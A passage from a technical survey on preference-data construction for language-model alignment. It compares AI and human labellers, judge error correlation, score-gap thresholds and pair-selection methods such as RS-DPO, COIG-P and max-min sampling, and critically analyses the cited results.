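| Labels from a same-size model against starting model | 68% | 59% | not tested | not tested |

For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately. They judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on model labels. But not every model can label such pairs. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) gives no agreement figure for Llama 3 on harmlessness because the model's safety training made too many of its judgements invalid.

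Training on model labels worked as well as training on human labels, even though the model labels were a poorer guide to human preferences. On new summary pairs, the reward model trained on human labels matched people's choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on model labels. Labels from the simplest prompt produced a more accurate reward model (77.9%) than labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning (74.2%), but the detailed prompt led to the better final model.

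In the same-size experiment, PaLM 2 Extra-Small supplied the labels for training another version of itself. Its labels matched people's on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but after the length correction they still led to the same 59% win rate as those from PaLM 2 Large. The most likely explanation is that many of its errors were random and partly averaged out over tens of thousands of pairs.

The labeller had general instruction training and the starting model had trained on summaries, so this wasn't strict self-labelling. A separate test on helpful dialogue used the same model as both labeller and starting model. The model rated single answers from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning instead of comparing pairs, and people preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time. On summaries, the model trained on direct ratings beat the one trained with a reward model built from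 the same-size labeller's pairs in 60% of comparisons. Turning judgements into pairs and then into a reward model seems to lose some information.

On summaries, a reward model trained on both human and model labels led to a 71% win rate over the starting model, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be chance. People's time may be better used labelling only the pairs that models judge badly. Constitutional AI did a crude version of this by topic, with people labelling helpfulness and a model labelling harmlessness. A developer could also give people the pairs on which a model's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped.

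### When the more accurate labeller trains a worse model

*AIR* (2025) also held the answers fixed and changed only the labeller, but both of its labellers were models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model, scored 94.3 on RewardBench, while Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to rate one answer at a time, scored 84.0. Each rated the same four answers per instruction, and *AIR* then used DPO to train a model on each labeller's pairs. Training on Llama's labels gave better results on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

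A ten-point lead in labelling accuracy did not produce better training data. RewardBench tests only whether a scorer ranks two answers correctly. To build training pairs, a labeller also has to choose among several answers from the same model, which may differ in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

Preference pairs built by human experts do not guarantee an improvement either. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts in Islamic ethics, theology and law spent about a year building some 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs. Experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred the model fine-tuned on the example answers to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements, and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs brought a much smaller advantage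 (28.0% to 20.9%) that was not statistically significant.

The way the experts built the pairs may explain this. They paired an answer they had written or corrected with a model answer they had marked as unacceptable. If the model had already learned from similar expert answers during fine-tuning, it had less to learn from these pairs. The experiment didn't include a model as labeller, so it doesn't show that a model would have done as well.

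### LLMAdBench: what the judges of 2026 miss

The original experiments used models that are now several generations old. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer judges in *LLMAdBench* on where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's reply, which has no obvious right answer. They took 258 conversations and put the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. In half the comparisons, a label marked the advertisement as sponsored.

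People compared the versions two at a time on six questions, including which version read more naturally, which advertisement they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall. They could also declare a tie. The judges got the same material and had to predict the human choice, without seeing any examples of earlier ones:

| Judge | Sponsored label | No label |
|---|---|---|
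| Best unadapted judge | 48.14% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.32% (GPT-5.4) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.25% | 36.52% |
| Qwen3-8B after DPO on human comparisons | 50.54% | 55.76% |

An 8-billion-parameter model ranked last among the judges before training on human choices and first afterward. It had learned something about these readers that the larger models didn't infer from the instructions, but it isn't a better judge in general.

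A sponsored label changes where people prefer an advertisement to appear in an answer. Ai and colleagues converted the choices into a score for each of four positions, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. The scores add up to 1, so 0.25 is neutral. Without the label, people liked the advertisement best late in the answer, which scored 0.352, compared with 0.281 for after the answer. With the label, the late position fell to 0.252 and the position after the answer rose to 0.364. Seven of the eight judges ranked the position after the answer first with or without the label. Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.688 without the label and 0.846 with it.

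The judges seem to apply a sensible general rule, that advertisements shouldn't interrupt an answer, far more rigidly than people do. A prompt that described people's tendencies or included some of their choices might narrow the gap. The result therefore applies to judges that get only instructions, which is how developers usually prompt them to label preference pairs.

Accuracy near 50% with three possible responses may not be far below the upper limit, because the human labels may be noisy. The benchmark has 258 conversations, six pairs of positions, two labelling conditions and six questions, which makes 18,576 combinations, the same as the number of human judgements. So each item has only one human label, and we can't tell how often a second person would have given the same one. When Ai and colleagues split the conversations into random halves, the position scores agreed closely, with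 a reliability of at least 0.95, but those scores average hundreds of choices and can be stable even when single choices are noisy.

The judges' inconsistency is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on human labels. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions, even the most stable judge gave inconsistent verdicts in 24.36% of comparisons, and the average across judges was 31.40%. So position bias is still common in judges from 2025 and 2026, at least when two answers are almost identical.

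### Why eight judges carry less information than eight opinions

A majority vote of the eight judges was also significantly less accurate than the small trained model. Like averaging, voting does little to correct errors that the judges share.

The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose each of $n$ judges has errors with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

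$$\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

With independent judges it would be $s^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured $\rho$ for several panels. It was 0.174 for six judges made from three small open models with two prompts each, and 0.56 for a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Applying these two values to panels of other sizes gives:

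| Error correlation | 3 judges | 8 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | no limit |
| 0.174 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Eight judges with a correlation of 0.174 carry about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise that number above 5.7. At a correlation of 0.56, the eight carry less information than two independent judges. These values describe how much averaging reduces random variation, but they don't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how good the judges are.

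Using frontier models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. On RewardBench, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate.

On RewardBench, the three frontier judges voted correctly on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six frontier and five open judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models had little advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% correct compared with 68.0%. Adding weaker judges for variety seems to make sense only when the strong ones aren't much more accurate.

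The 0.56 may also overstate the correlation between the frontier judges' real mistakes. An error here means a disagreement with the benchmark's label, and accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 3.3% of pairs. Each judge would then appear to be wrong 8% of the time, as these judges did, and the measured correlation would be 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among small open models. But those models make so many errors themselves that the test is weak evidence about frontier judges.

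Shared errors can also mislead people who compare two systems by pooling many judges' votes. Hossain and colleagues tested this with samples of 100 pairs, each labeled by ten judges. In up to 28% of samples, the difference between systems was significant when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent but not when they counted each pair once.

### Keeping only the answers that evaluators agree on

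Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, used agreement to select training data. Their method, DMAPO, works as follows:

1. Mistral-7B-Instruct writes four answers to each of 13,559 prompts, or 54,236 in total.
2. Three copies of Qwen3-8B rate every answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness.
3. A fourth copy looks for flaws and deducts up to 0.15 points from all three scores.
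4. An answer counts as good if every score is at least 7 and as bad if every score is at most 4, provided the variance of the scores is below 2.5. All other answers drop out.

The filter kept only 951 good and 920 bad answers, 3.45% of the total. "Agreement" here means that one model, Qwen3-8B, rated an answer good on all three qualities or bad on all three, not that several judges independently reached the same verdict. Nobody checked the labels against human ones.

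Yao and colleagues trained Mistral with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. The model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, rose from 7.41 to 7.50, while KTO on 20,000 existing examples lowered it to 7.25. But its maths score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness rating penalises long derivations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

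The same data was less useful as preference pairs. Only 614 prompts had both a good and a bad answer, which left 742 pairs. Mistral scored 7.35 after DPO on these strictly filtered pairs, compared with 7.08 after DPO on 10,000 ordinary pairs and 7.41 without DPO.

Two details make it hard to tell which part of the filter helped. First, three scores between 7 and 10, or between 1 and 4, have a population variance of at most 2, so the variance limit of 2.5 should never exclude anything. (With sample variance, whole-number scores would exceed the limit only in combinations such as 7, 7 and 10.) Yet removing the limit reportedly raised the number of examples from 1,871 to 4,297. Second, the effect of the flaw-finding copy seems too large for the number of answers it removed. It removed only 172 more answers, but the MT-Bench score rose by 0.26, more than the 0.19 gained by cutting 54,236 answers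 to 2,043.

DMAPO saves training time but not total computation. Training took 0.6 of its 13.8 GPU hours, and most of the rest went into writing and rating answers that the filter then discarded.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

A model judge that helped to create the training data may be a poor choice for testing the result, because it may have self-preference bias, a tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality deserves. A high win rate for its own answers isn't enough to prove this bias, since those answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues' comparison with human voters was too limited to settle whether model judges have it.

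A model trained on another model's answers or labels may pick up that model's preferences, and a judge related to that model will then give higher scores to answers that reflect them. Researchers named this problem "preference leakage" in 2025. The judge may be the same model that made the data, a model trained on that model's output, or another member of its family. COIG-P is exposed to this problem because it used GPT-4o both for its training data and for grading.

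Yao and colleagues' experiments allow a small test. They repeated the filtering with other evaluators, trained a model on each selection, and had GPT-4o compare it with a model trained by SimPO, a variant of DPO. The margin is the share of wins minus the share of losses:

| Evaluator that filtered the answers | Margin according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.4 points |
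| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.5 points |

If leakage were strong here, we'd expect GPT-4o to favor the model trained on data selected by its smaller relative, GPT-4o-mini. Instead, it favored the model trained on Qwen's selection, as did Claude Opus 4.7, by a similar margin of 24.1 points. But with only 129 prompts, the test could easily miss a modest effect. GPT-4o-mini also only selected among answers that Mistral had written, and leakage may well be stronger when the related model writes the answers too.

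### An audit of open preference datasets

Another way to check labels is to score existing pairs with a model that wasn't used to make them. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues did this for five open datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), using a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. It agreed with the labels more often in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to recognise.

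The 20% to 30% of labels that the reward model disagreed with aren't necessarily wrong. Two people disagree about as often on pairs of summaries, and the reward model also makes errors, although a second reward model gave similar results. The disagreement rate was in the same range for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, and HelpSteer, which people labeled, so the audit doesn't show that either source is clearly more reliable. Most score gaps in HelpSteer were close to zero, and disagreement is expected when answers are that similar.

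Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset from all five. They kept pairs with well-written prompts in which the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen answer a fairly high score. This first version of 170,000 pairs hardly improved on TuluDPO, the best of the originals. Over 14 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.16 instead of 53.96, and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 60.48 instead of 59.56. Adding 17,000 maths and coding pairs and another 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning raised the averages to 56.04 and 62.05. The final dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and produced better results on all eight models they tested.

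Most of Llama's improvement came after the main filter, when pairs were added back to restore the balance of tasks. All the added maths and coding pairs had to pass the reward model's check, so disagreement with an independent scorer may still be a useful reason to drop a pair. But removing disputed pairs also changes which subjects the remaining data covers, and that mattered at least as much here.

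## What a score-gap threshold does: the COIG-P experiment

Developers who check labels with a second scorer, as Djuhera and colleagues did, have to score every answer again. A score-gap threshold uses only the judges' existing scores and removes pairs whose answers received nearly equal scores. Wu and colleagues chose COIG-P's threshold of 2 by training the same model on pairs filtered at several thresholds.

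### One thousand questions and one 7-billion-parameter model

The COIG-P researchers drew 1,000 questions at random from the dataset and paired the answers to each question in every possible way. At 105 pairs per question, this gave up to 105,000 candidates. For each threshold from 0 to 4, they removed the pairs with a smaller score gap, trained Infinity-Instruct Qwen2 7B on the rest, and had GPT-4o grade the resulting model on AlignBench. A threshold of 0 requires only that the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one.

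AlignBench scores broadly rose up to a threshold of 2 and then gradually fell. Wu and colleagues plot the scores without listing the values, but the changes must be small. The graph shows the overall, language and reasoning scores on a vertical axis that runs only from 4.6 to 5.6. Before training, the model scored 5.46 on language and 4.46 on reasoning. If that gap stayed nearly as wide, no curve can have moved by more than a few tenths of a point.

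Some of the thresholds may also be the same filter. If the judges gave only whole numbers, as the maths prompt requires, the gaps that each threshold keeps depend on whether a pair needs "at least" that gap, as in the paper's text, or "more than" that gap, as in its diagram:

| Threshold | Gaps kept under "at least" | Gaps kept under "more than" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ties) | 1 or more | 1 or more |
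| 1 | 1 or more | 2 or more |
| 2 | 2 or more | 3 or more |
| 3 | 3 or more | 4 or more |
| 4 | 4 or more | 5 or more |

If the threshold means "at least", thresholds of 0 and 1 produce identical training data, so any difference between their results is due to chance. If it means "more than", the best filter kept only pairs with a gap of 3 or more.

The experiment used one model and one benchmark, and the paper reports no repeated runs. A peak that is a few tenths of a point high could easily move to a neighbouring threshold in a second run. GPT-4o was also one of the judges that scored the training answers, so the threshold that scored highest may have done so partly because it best teaches a model GPT-4o's preferences. Wu and colleagues then used AlignBench again to evaluate the finished dataset. Reusing the benchmark slightly favours COIG-P over datasets that were not tuned on it.

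### Why removing close pairs should help

A simple noise model explains the rise. Its numbers are an illustration and don't come from COIG-P.

Suppose the true quality of the answers to a question is normally distributed with standard deviation $q$, and the judge adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$ to each score. For two random answers, let $d$ be the true difference in quality and $g$ the observed score gap. The variances of the two answers add, so $d$ has variance $2q^2$ and $g$ has variance $2(q^2+s^2)$.

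An observed gap overstates the true difference on average, because some of it is error. Given $g$, the true difference has

$$\text{mean } \frac{q^2}{q^2+s^2}\,g \quad\text{and variance } \frac{2q^2s^2}{q^2+s^2}$$

The label is right if $d$ is above zero. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the probability of that:

$$P(\text{label right} \mid g) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q\,g}{s\sqrt{2(q^2+s^2)}}\right)$$

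Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. A threshold of $t$ keeps a share of $2\,[1-\Phi(t/\sqrt{2(q^2+s^2)})]$ of all random pairs. With $q = 1.5$ and $s = 1$:

| Threshold | Pairs kept | Labels right at exactly this gap | Labels right among all kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 81% |
| 1 | 70% | 72% | 90% |
| 2 | 43% | 88% | 96% |
| 3 | 24% | 96% | 99% |

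Each one-point increase in the threshold removes fewer wrong labels than the last, and more right labels for each wrong one. Out of 1,000 random pairs, a threshold of 1 removes 118 wrong labels and 187 right ones, or about 1.6 right labels for each wrong one. Raising the threshold to 2 removes another 51 wrong labels and 211 right ones, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Raising it to 3 removes another 15 wrong labels and 179 right ones, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

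The first increases in the threshold may well be worth the pairs they discard, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the rest of the data. But by the last increase, hardly any wrong labels are left to remove.

The model overestimates real judges, because their errors depend on the answers. If a judge overrates long answers, the score gap widens when the longer answer wins and narrows when the shorter one does. A threshold then removes more of the pairs in which the shorter answer won, so the remaining training data favors length even more strongly.

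### Why the scores may fall above 2

The most obvious cause of the fall is that a higher threshold leaves fewer pairs. In the noise model, a threshold of 3 keeps a little over half as many pairs as a threshold of 2. If Wu and colleagues made one pass through the data, as they did for their main models, the smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps.

A high threshold can also remove whole questions and leave pairs that repeat the same few bad answers. Suppose eight of the fifteen answers to an easy question score 7 and the other seven score 8. They form 56 pairs with a gap of 1, and a threshold of 2 removes all of them. If fourteen answers to another question score 8 and one scores 5, a threshold of 3 keeps fourteen pairs, all with the same rejected answer.

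The remaining pairs may also be too easy to tell apart, as with RLCD's off-topic story outlines. The implicit reward gap on such a pair grows quickly, so its gradient weight falls towards zero and the model soon learns nothing more from it. Very wide gaps may even do harm.

The experiment can't separate these causes, because the number of pairs changed with every threshold. The mix of subjects probably changed too, which matters because training on one subject alone, novels, produced most of COIG-P's gain. A better test would use the same number of pairs and the same questions at every threshold, and train several models on each set.

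The best threshold for the full dataset depends on what caused the fall. If the cause was a shortage of pairs, a stricter threshold than 2 could work on the full dataset, which has 93 times as many questions as the experiment. If the contrasts were too easy, more questions wouldn't help, and 2 might still be the best choice.

### Why a threshold of 2 doesn't carry over to other data

In the noise model, the reliability of a given gap depends on how much the answers differ in quality and how large the judge's errors are. Changing these assumptions changes what a gap of 2 is worth:

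| Setting | $q$ | $s$ | Labels right at a gap of 2 | Gap at which 88% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 1.5 | 1 | 88% | 2.0 |
| Same scores on a scale twice as long | 3 | 2 | 72% | 4.0 |
| Less accurate judge | 1.5 | 2 | 66% | 5.5 |
| Answers closer in quality | 0.5 | 1 | 74% | 3.7 |

The last row matters when one model writes all the answers, whether it scores them itself or a separate judge does. Those answers probably differ less in quality than answers from COIG-P's fifteen models, so judge error would account for more of any observed score gap. A threshold that works for answers from a pool of models may therefore let through too many wrong labels when all the answers are on-policy.

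Judges also use the same scale differently. COIG-P draws one of its eight judges at random for each question. If one judge gives almost every answer a 7 or an 8, a threshold of 2 removes nearly all of its questions, while a judge whose scores range from 3 to 9 supplies many pairs. The threshold therefore affects how much each judge influences the data, and the judge with the widest spread isn't necessarily the most accurate.

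Rounding also makes score gaps imprecise. If a judge's unrounded scores for two answers are 6.4 and 7.6, they round to 6 and 8, a gap of 2. Scores of 5.6 and 8.4 also round to 6 and 8. A gap of 2 between whole-number scores can therefore represent an unrounded gap of anything from just over 1 to just under 3. A developer can set the threshold much more finely with continuous scores or averages of many ratings, but averaging also reduces the errors, which changes the best threshold.

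A developer could instead ask people to judge about a hundred pairs at each score gap and set the threshold where the labels become reliable enough. This would measure label accuracy directly, but it wouldn't show how much data training needs.

### RS-DPO: thresholds on a reward model's confidence

An earlier experiment used a different scale. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, had the model in training write the answers and a reward model score them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 9,000 Open Assistant conversations and sampled sixteen answers to each of 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. That makes 120 pairs per prompt, or 1.24 million in total. A pair goes into training if

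$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{T}\right) > \eta$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\eta$ is the threshold and $T$ is a temperature. At $T = 1$, the left-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller prefers the chosen answer. A threshold of 0.85 therefore keeps a pair only if the reward model is more than 85% confident in the label.

Khaki and colleagues varied $\eta$ in one experiment and $T$ in another, but the two settings do the same thing. The rule is equivalent to requiring a reward gap above $T \log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, so we can put all seven runs on one scale:

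| Smallest reward gap | $\eta$ | $T$ | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |
| 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 63,796 | 5.31 | 77.3% |
| 1.56 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 45,668 | 5.51 | 76.9% |
| 1.73 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| 1.91 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 22,951 | 5.40 | 71.0% |
| 2.08 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 16,160 | 5.43 | 71.3% |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |

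Every threshold improved on the model's results before preference training, which were a score of 5.12 on MT-Bench and a 60.2% win rate on AlpacaEval. The MT-Bench score was highest in the middle of the table, as in the COIG-P experiment, but the AlpacaEval win rate was highest at the loosest threshold. This version of AlpacaEval uses a plain win rate over 300 questions against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and longer answers may have raised it.

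The first two rows use practically the same filter, so they are an accidental repeat of the same experiment. Their scores differ by 0.05 on MT-Bench and 2.3 points on AlpacaEval. One repeat can't measure the noise precisely, but it suggests that many of the smaller differences in the table are noise.

A gap of about 2 keeps only 1.3% of the possible pairs here, compared with 43% in the noise model. Moving a threshold between reward models can also change how many pairs it keeps. Khaki and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12,193 questions from WebGPT, using two reward models with the same architecture. One had trained on a broad mix of preference data and the other only on WebGPT comparisons:

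| $\eta$ | Broad reward model: pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | WebGPT-only reward model: pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 70,510 | 5.20 | 67.6% | 29,698 | 5.31 | 72.9% |
| 0.85 | 33,755 | 5.35 | 74.9% | 11,458 | 5.24 | 72.3% |
| 0.90 | 12,611 | 5.35 | 71.9% | 3,449 | 5.13 | 68.9% |

The broad reward model gave wider score gaps than the other, so each threshold kept two to four times as many pairs. The best threshold was 0.85 with the broad reward model and 0.80 with the other. The 0.85 threshold tied for first on MT-Bench. Both thresholds left about 30,000 pairs, so the amount of data may matter as much as the threshold.

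Khaki and colleagues tried to control for data size, but only at a threshold of 0.90. On the Anthropic prompts, they cut the 12,795 pairs to 10,300, the number that max-min selection produces. The MT-Bench score fell from 5.44 to 5.37, while max-min selection scored 5.34. They conclude that their method still performs better, but its lead of 0.03 is smaller than the difference between the two nearly identical runs. They didn't cut the sets from the looser thresholds to the same size, so the RS-DPO experiments don't separate the effect of label accuracy from that of data size either.

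A threshold also discards a pair whose score gap is just below the limit while giving full weight to one just above it. *Ada-RS* (2026), a method that teaches models when to think before answering, avoids this hard limit with rejection sampling, which keeps each candidate pair with a probability that depends on the rewards.

### Finding clear pairs without a judge

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, call the absolute difference between two answers' quality scores "preference clarity". This is the score gap without its sign. They tried to find clear pairs without using any quality scores, by computing how probable each answer is under the reference model. A pair stays in the data if

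$$\left| \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|} \right| \ge \delta$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −120 over 200 tokens and the rejected one has −270 over 150 tokens. The averages are −0.6 and −1.8 per token, so the pair has a difference of 1.2 and passes a threshold of 1.

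The formula uses the absolute value, so the pair would pass just as easily if the rejected answer were the more probable one. The filter therefore doesn't check whether a label is right. On UltraFeedback, however, pairs with larger probability differences also had larger gaps between GPT-4's scores, so the filter does select clearer pairs on average.

Diwan and colleagues then trained three models with DPO on the filtered data. The table gives their MT-Bench scores, with the share of the 64,000 pairs that each filter kept:

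| Model | All pairs | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 1$ | $\delta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 7.13 (70%) | 6.97 (48%) | 6.99 (21%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.40 | not reported | 7.77 (57%) | 7.80 (31%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.74 | not reported | 7.88 (57%) | 7.85 (48%) |

No single threshold was best for all three models. Llama 3 8B improved the most. Its scores on coding, maths and reasoning rose by nearly a point, but those categories contain only 30 of MT-Bench's 80 questions. Llama 3.1 gained 0.14, which is hardly more than the changes of about 0.1 that Diwan and colleagues saw when they raised $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

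The experiments may also have used a different scale for $\delta$ from the one in the formula. Under the formula, a difference of 2 means that the tokens of one answer are on average about seven times as probable as those of the other, which seems too large a gap for 31% to 48% of ordinary answer pairs. Anyone reusing these thresholds should first check how many pairs they keep.

Diwan and colleagues didn't train on random subsets of the same size, so some of the gain may come from shorter training instead of clearer pairs. They also didn't filter by GPT-4's score gap, a comparison that would have shown how well the probabilities replace a judge. But no model trained on filtered data did worse than the one trained on the full dataset, even when the filter removed 79% of the pairs. Losing data seems to matter little when there are 64,000 pairs to start from, which suggests that the best threshold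 for a large dataset may be stricter than the one that works on 1,000 questions.

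## When the widest gap is not the best: reward-distribution and safety experiments

A wider score gap does not always make a better preference pair. Developers with enough data can keep only pairs with wide gaps, and they can widen the gaps further by sampling more answers. The best of 200 answers should score higher than the best of five, and the worst should score lower. But in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that max-min selection, which pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, does not improve with every extra answer.

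### Two hundred answers to each prompt

The experiments trained four models, two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on their own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. ArmoRM, a separate reward model, scored the answers. The table shows how max-min selection worked for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% before training. The middle column gives the average gap we should expect if the scores follow a normal distribution, in standard deviations (SD):

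| Answers per prompt | Expected max-min gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 SD | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.3 SD | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 SD | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 SD | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 SD | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.9 SD | 42.0% |

The first few extra answers helped a lot, but the win rate was lower with 60 or more answers than with five. None of the other three models improved steadily either.

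Xiao and colleagues then looked for better pairs among the same answers. For each prompt, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 200 scores and took the answers closest to seven points: the lowest score, the highest score, the mean, and 1 and 2 SD on either side of the mean. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points, producing 84 trained models.

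Suppose the scores for one prompt have a mean of 10 and an SD of 2, with 4.5 the lowest and 15.5 the highest. These scores are made up, but the win rates are the real ones for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on that pairing for every prompt:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (15.5) | Lowest (4.5) | 11 | 43.1% |
| Highest (15.5) | 2 SD below the mean (6) | 9.5 | 48.1% |
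| 2 SD above the mean (14) | 2 SD below the mean (6) | 8 | 48.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean (14) | 1 SD above the mean (12) | 2 | 34.6% |

In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of answers score more than 2 SD below the mean, so the rejected answer in the second and third rows is roughly the fifth-worst of 200. Using it instead of the worst answer added 5 points to the win rate.

The model trained on pairs only 1 SD apart did far worse, though it still beat the untrained model. Both answers in these pairs are good, and the reward model may often have ranked them wrongly. This agrees with the COIG-P experiment, where scores rose as the threshold increased to 2 and then fell.

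The best pairing scored 48.18%, about 3 points above the 45.23% from the usual method, max-min selection from five answers. This is a small gain for forty times as many answers. The true gain may be even smaller, because SimPO's developers had reported 48.2% for the usual method on the same model, which differs from the 45.23% result by as much as the gain itself.

The 5-point difference between the worst and fifth-worst answers is better evidence, because both runs come from the same experiment. Xiao and colleagues also tried rejected answers at 3 and 4 SD below the mean. Fewer than one answer in 700 should score that low, so the closest answer was usually the lowest-scored one, and these runs nearly repeated max-min selection. The three win rates were 43.1%, 43.6% and 44.1%, so a 5-point difference is unlikely to be chance.

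### Why the lowest-scored answer makes a poor rejected one

Xiao and colleagues explain the decline with extreme-value theory. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ scores grows roughly as

$$2s\sqrt{2\log n}$$

They put this gap into $\log \sigma(\cdot)$, the function in the DPO loss. This function flattens as the gap grows, so the model learns less and less from the pair and may overfit to outliers. In support of this, training loss was lowest on the max-min pairs even though the resulting model was not the best.

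However, the DPO loss depends on the implicit reward gap, which starts at zero even for extreme pairs. This gap may grow faster for extreme pairs, but the Llama models were trained with $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the loss flatten slowly. A log-ratio difference of 40 reduces a pair's gradient weight to 0.018 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 0.40 at $\beta = 0.01$.

The results with 400 answers also count against an explanation based on the width of the gap:

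| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Expected gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2 SD below the mean | 5.0 SD | 49.1% |
| 2 SD above the mean | Lowest | 5.0 SD | 39.4% |

If the scores are roughly symmetrical, these two pairings have the same average gap, yet their win rates differ by almost 10 points. The problem seems to be the lowest-scored answer. An answer that ranks last out of 400 may be obviously broken, for example because it repeats itself or stops halfway. The model rarely writes such answers, so learning to avoid them changes little.

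A rejected answer anywhere from average to fairly bad seems to work, so its exact position matters less than Xiao and colleagues suggest when they call 2 SD below the mean crucial. With 400 answers and the highest-scored one as the chosen answer, the win rate was 49.1% when the rejected answer was 2 SD below the mean, 48.3% at 1 SD below, and 48.2% at the mean. It fell to 42.3% at 1 SD above the mean and 28.4% at 2 SD above.

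This also explains why their simpler recipe works. It uses the best of all $n$ answers as chosen and the worst of five random answers as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for 2 SD below the mean, although in a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 SD below. With this recipe, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With Skywork as the reward model instead of ArmoRM, the win rate rose and then levelled off.

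Pairing by standard deviations produces a pair from every prompt, even if all its answers are equally good. The scores would then differ only because of the reward model's errors, and the label would be arbitrary. A score-gap threshold would drop such a prompt, so it could make sense to use both methods.

### Less is More: combining two kinds of gap

A reward model's errors matter less if another scorer can detect them. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) select from existing preference pairs using two score gaps, one from Skywork and the other the implicit reward gap of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. The two gaps were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, so each contains information the other lacks. Implicit gaps from a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model were strongly correlated, which suggests that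 a small model is enough for this step.

The method, BeeS, first turns each gap $g_i$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(g_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}$$

The clip replaces any gap below $L$ with $L$ and any gap above $U$ with $U$, and the developer chooses both limits. BeeS treats $p_i$ as the probability that the label is right according to scorer $i$, and combines the two probabilities as if the scorers made independent errors:

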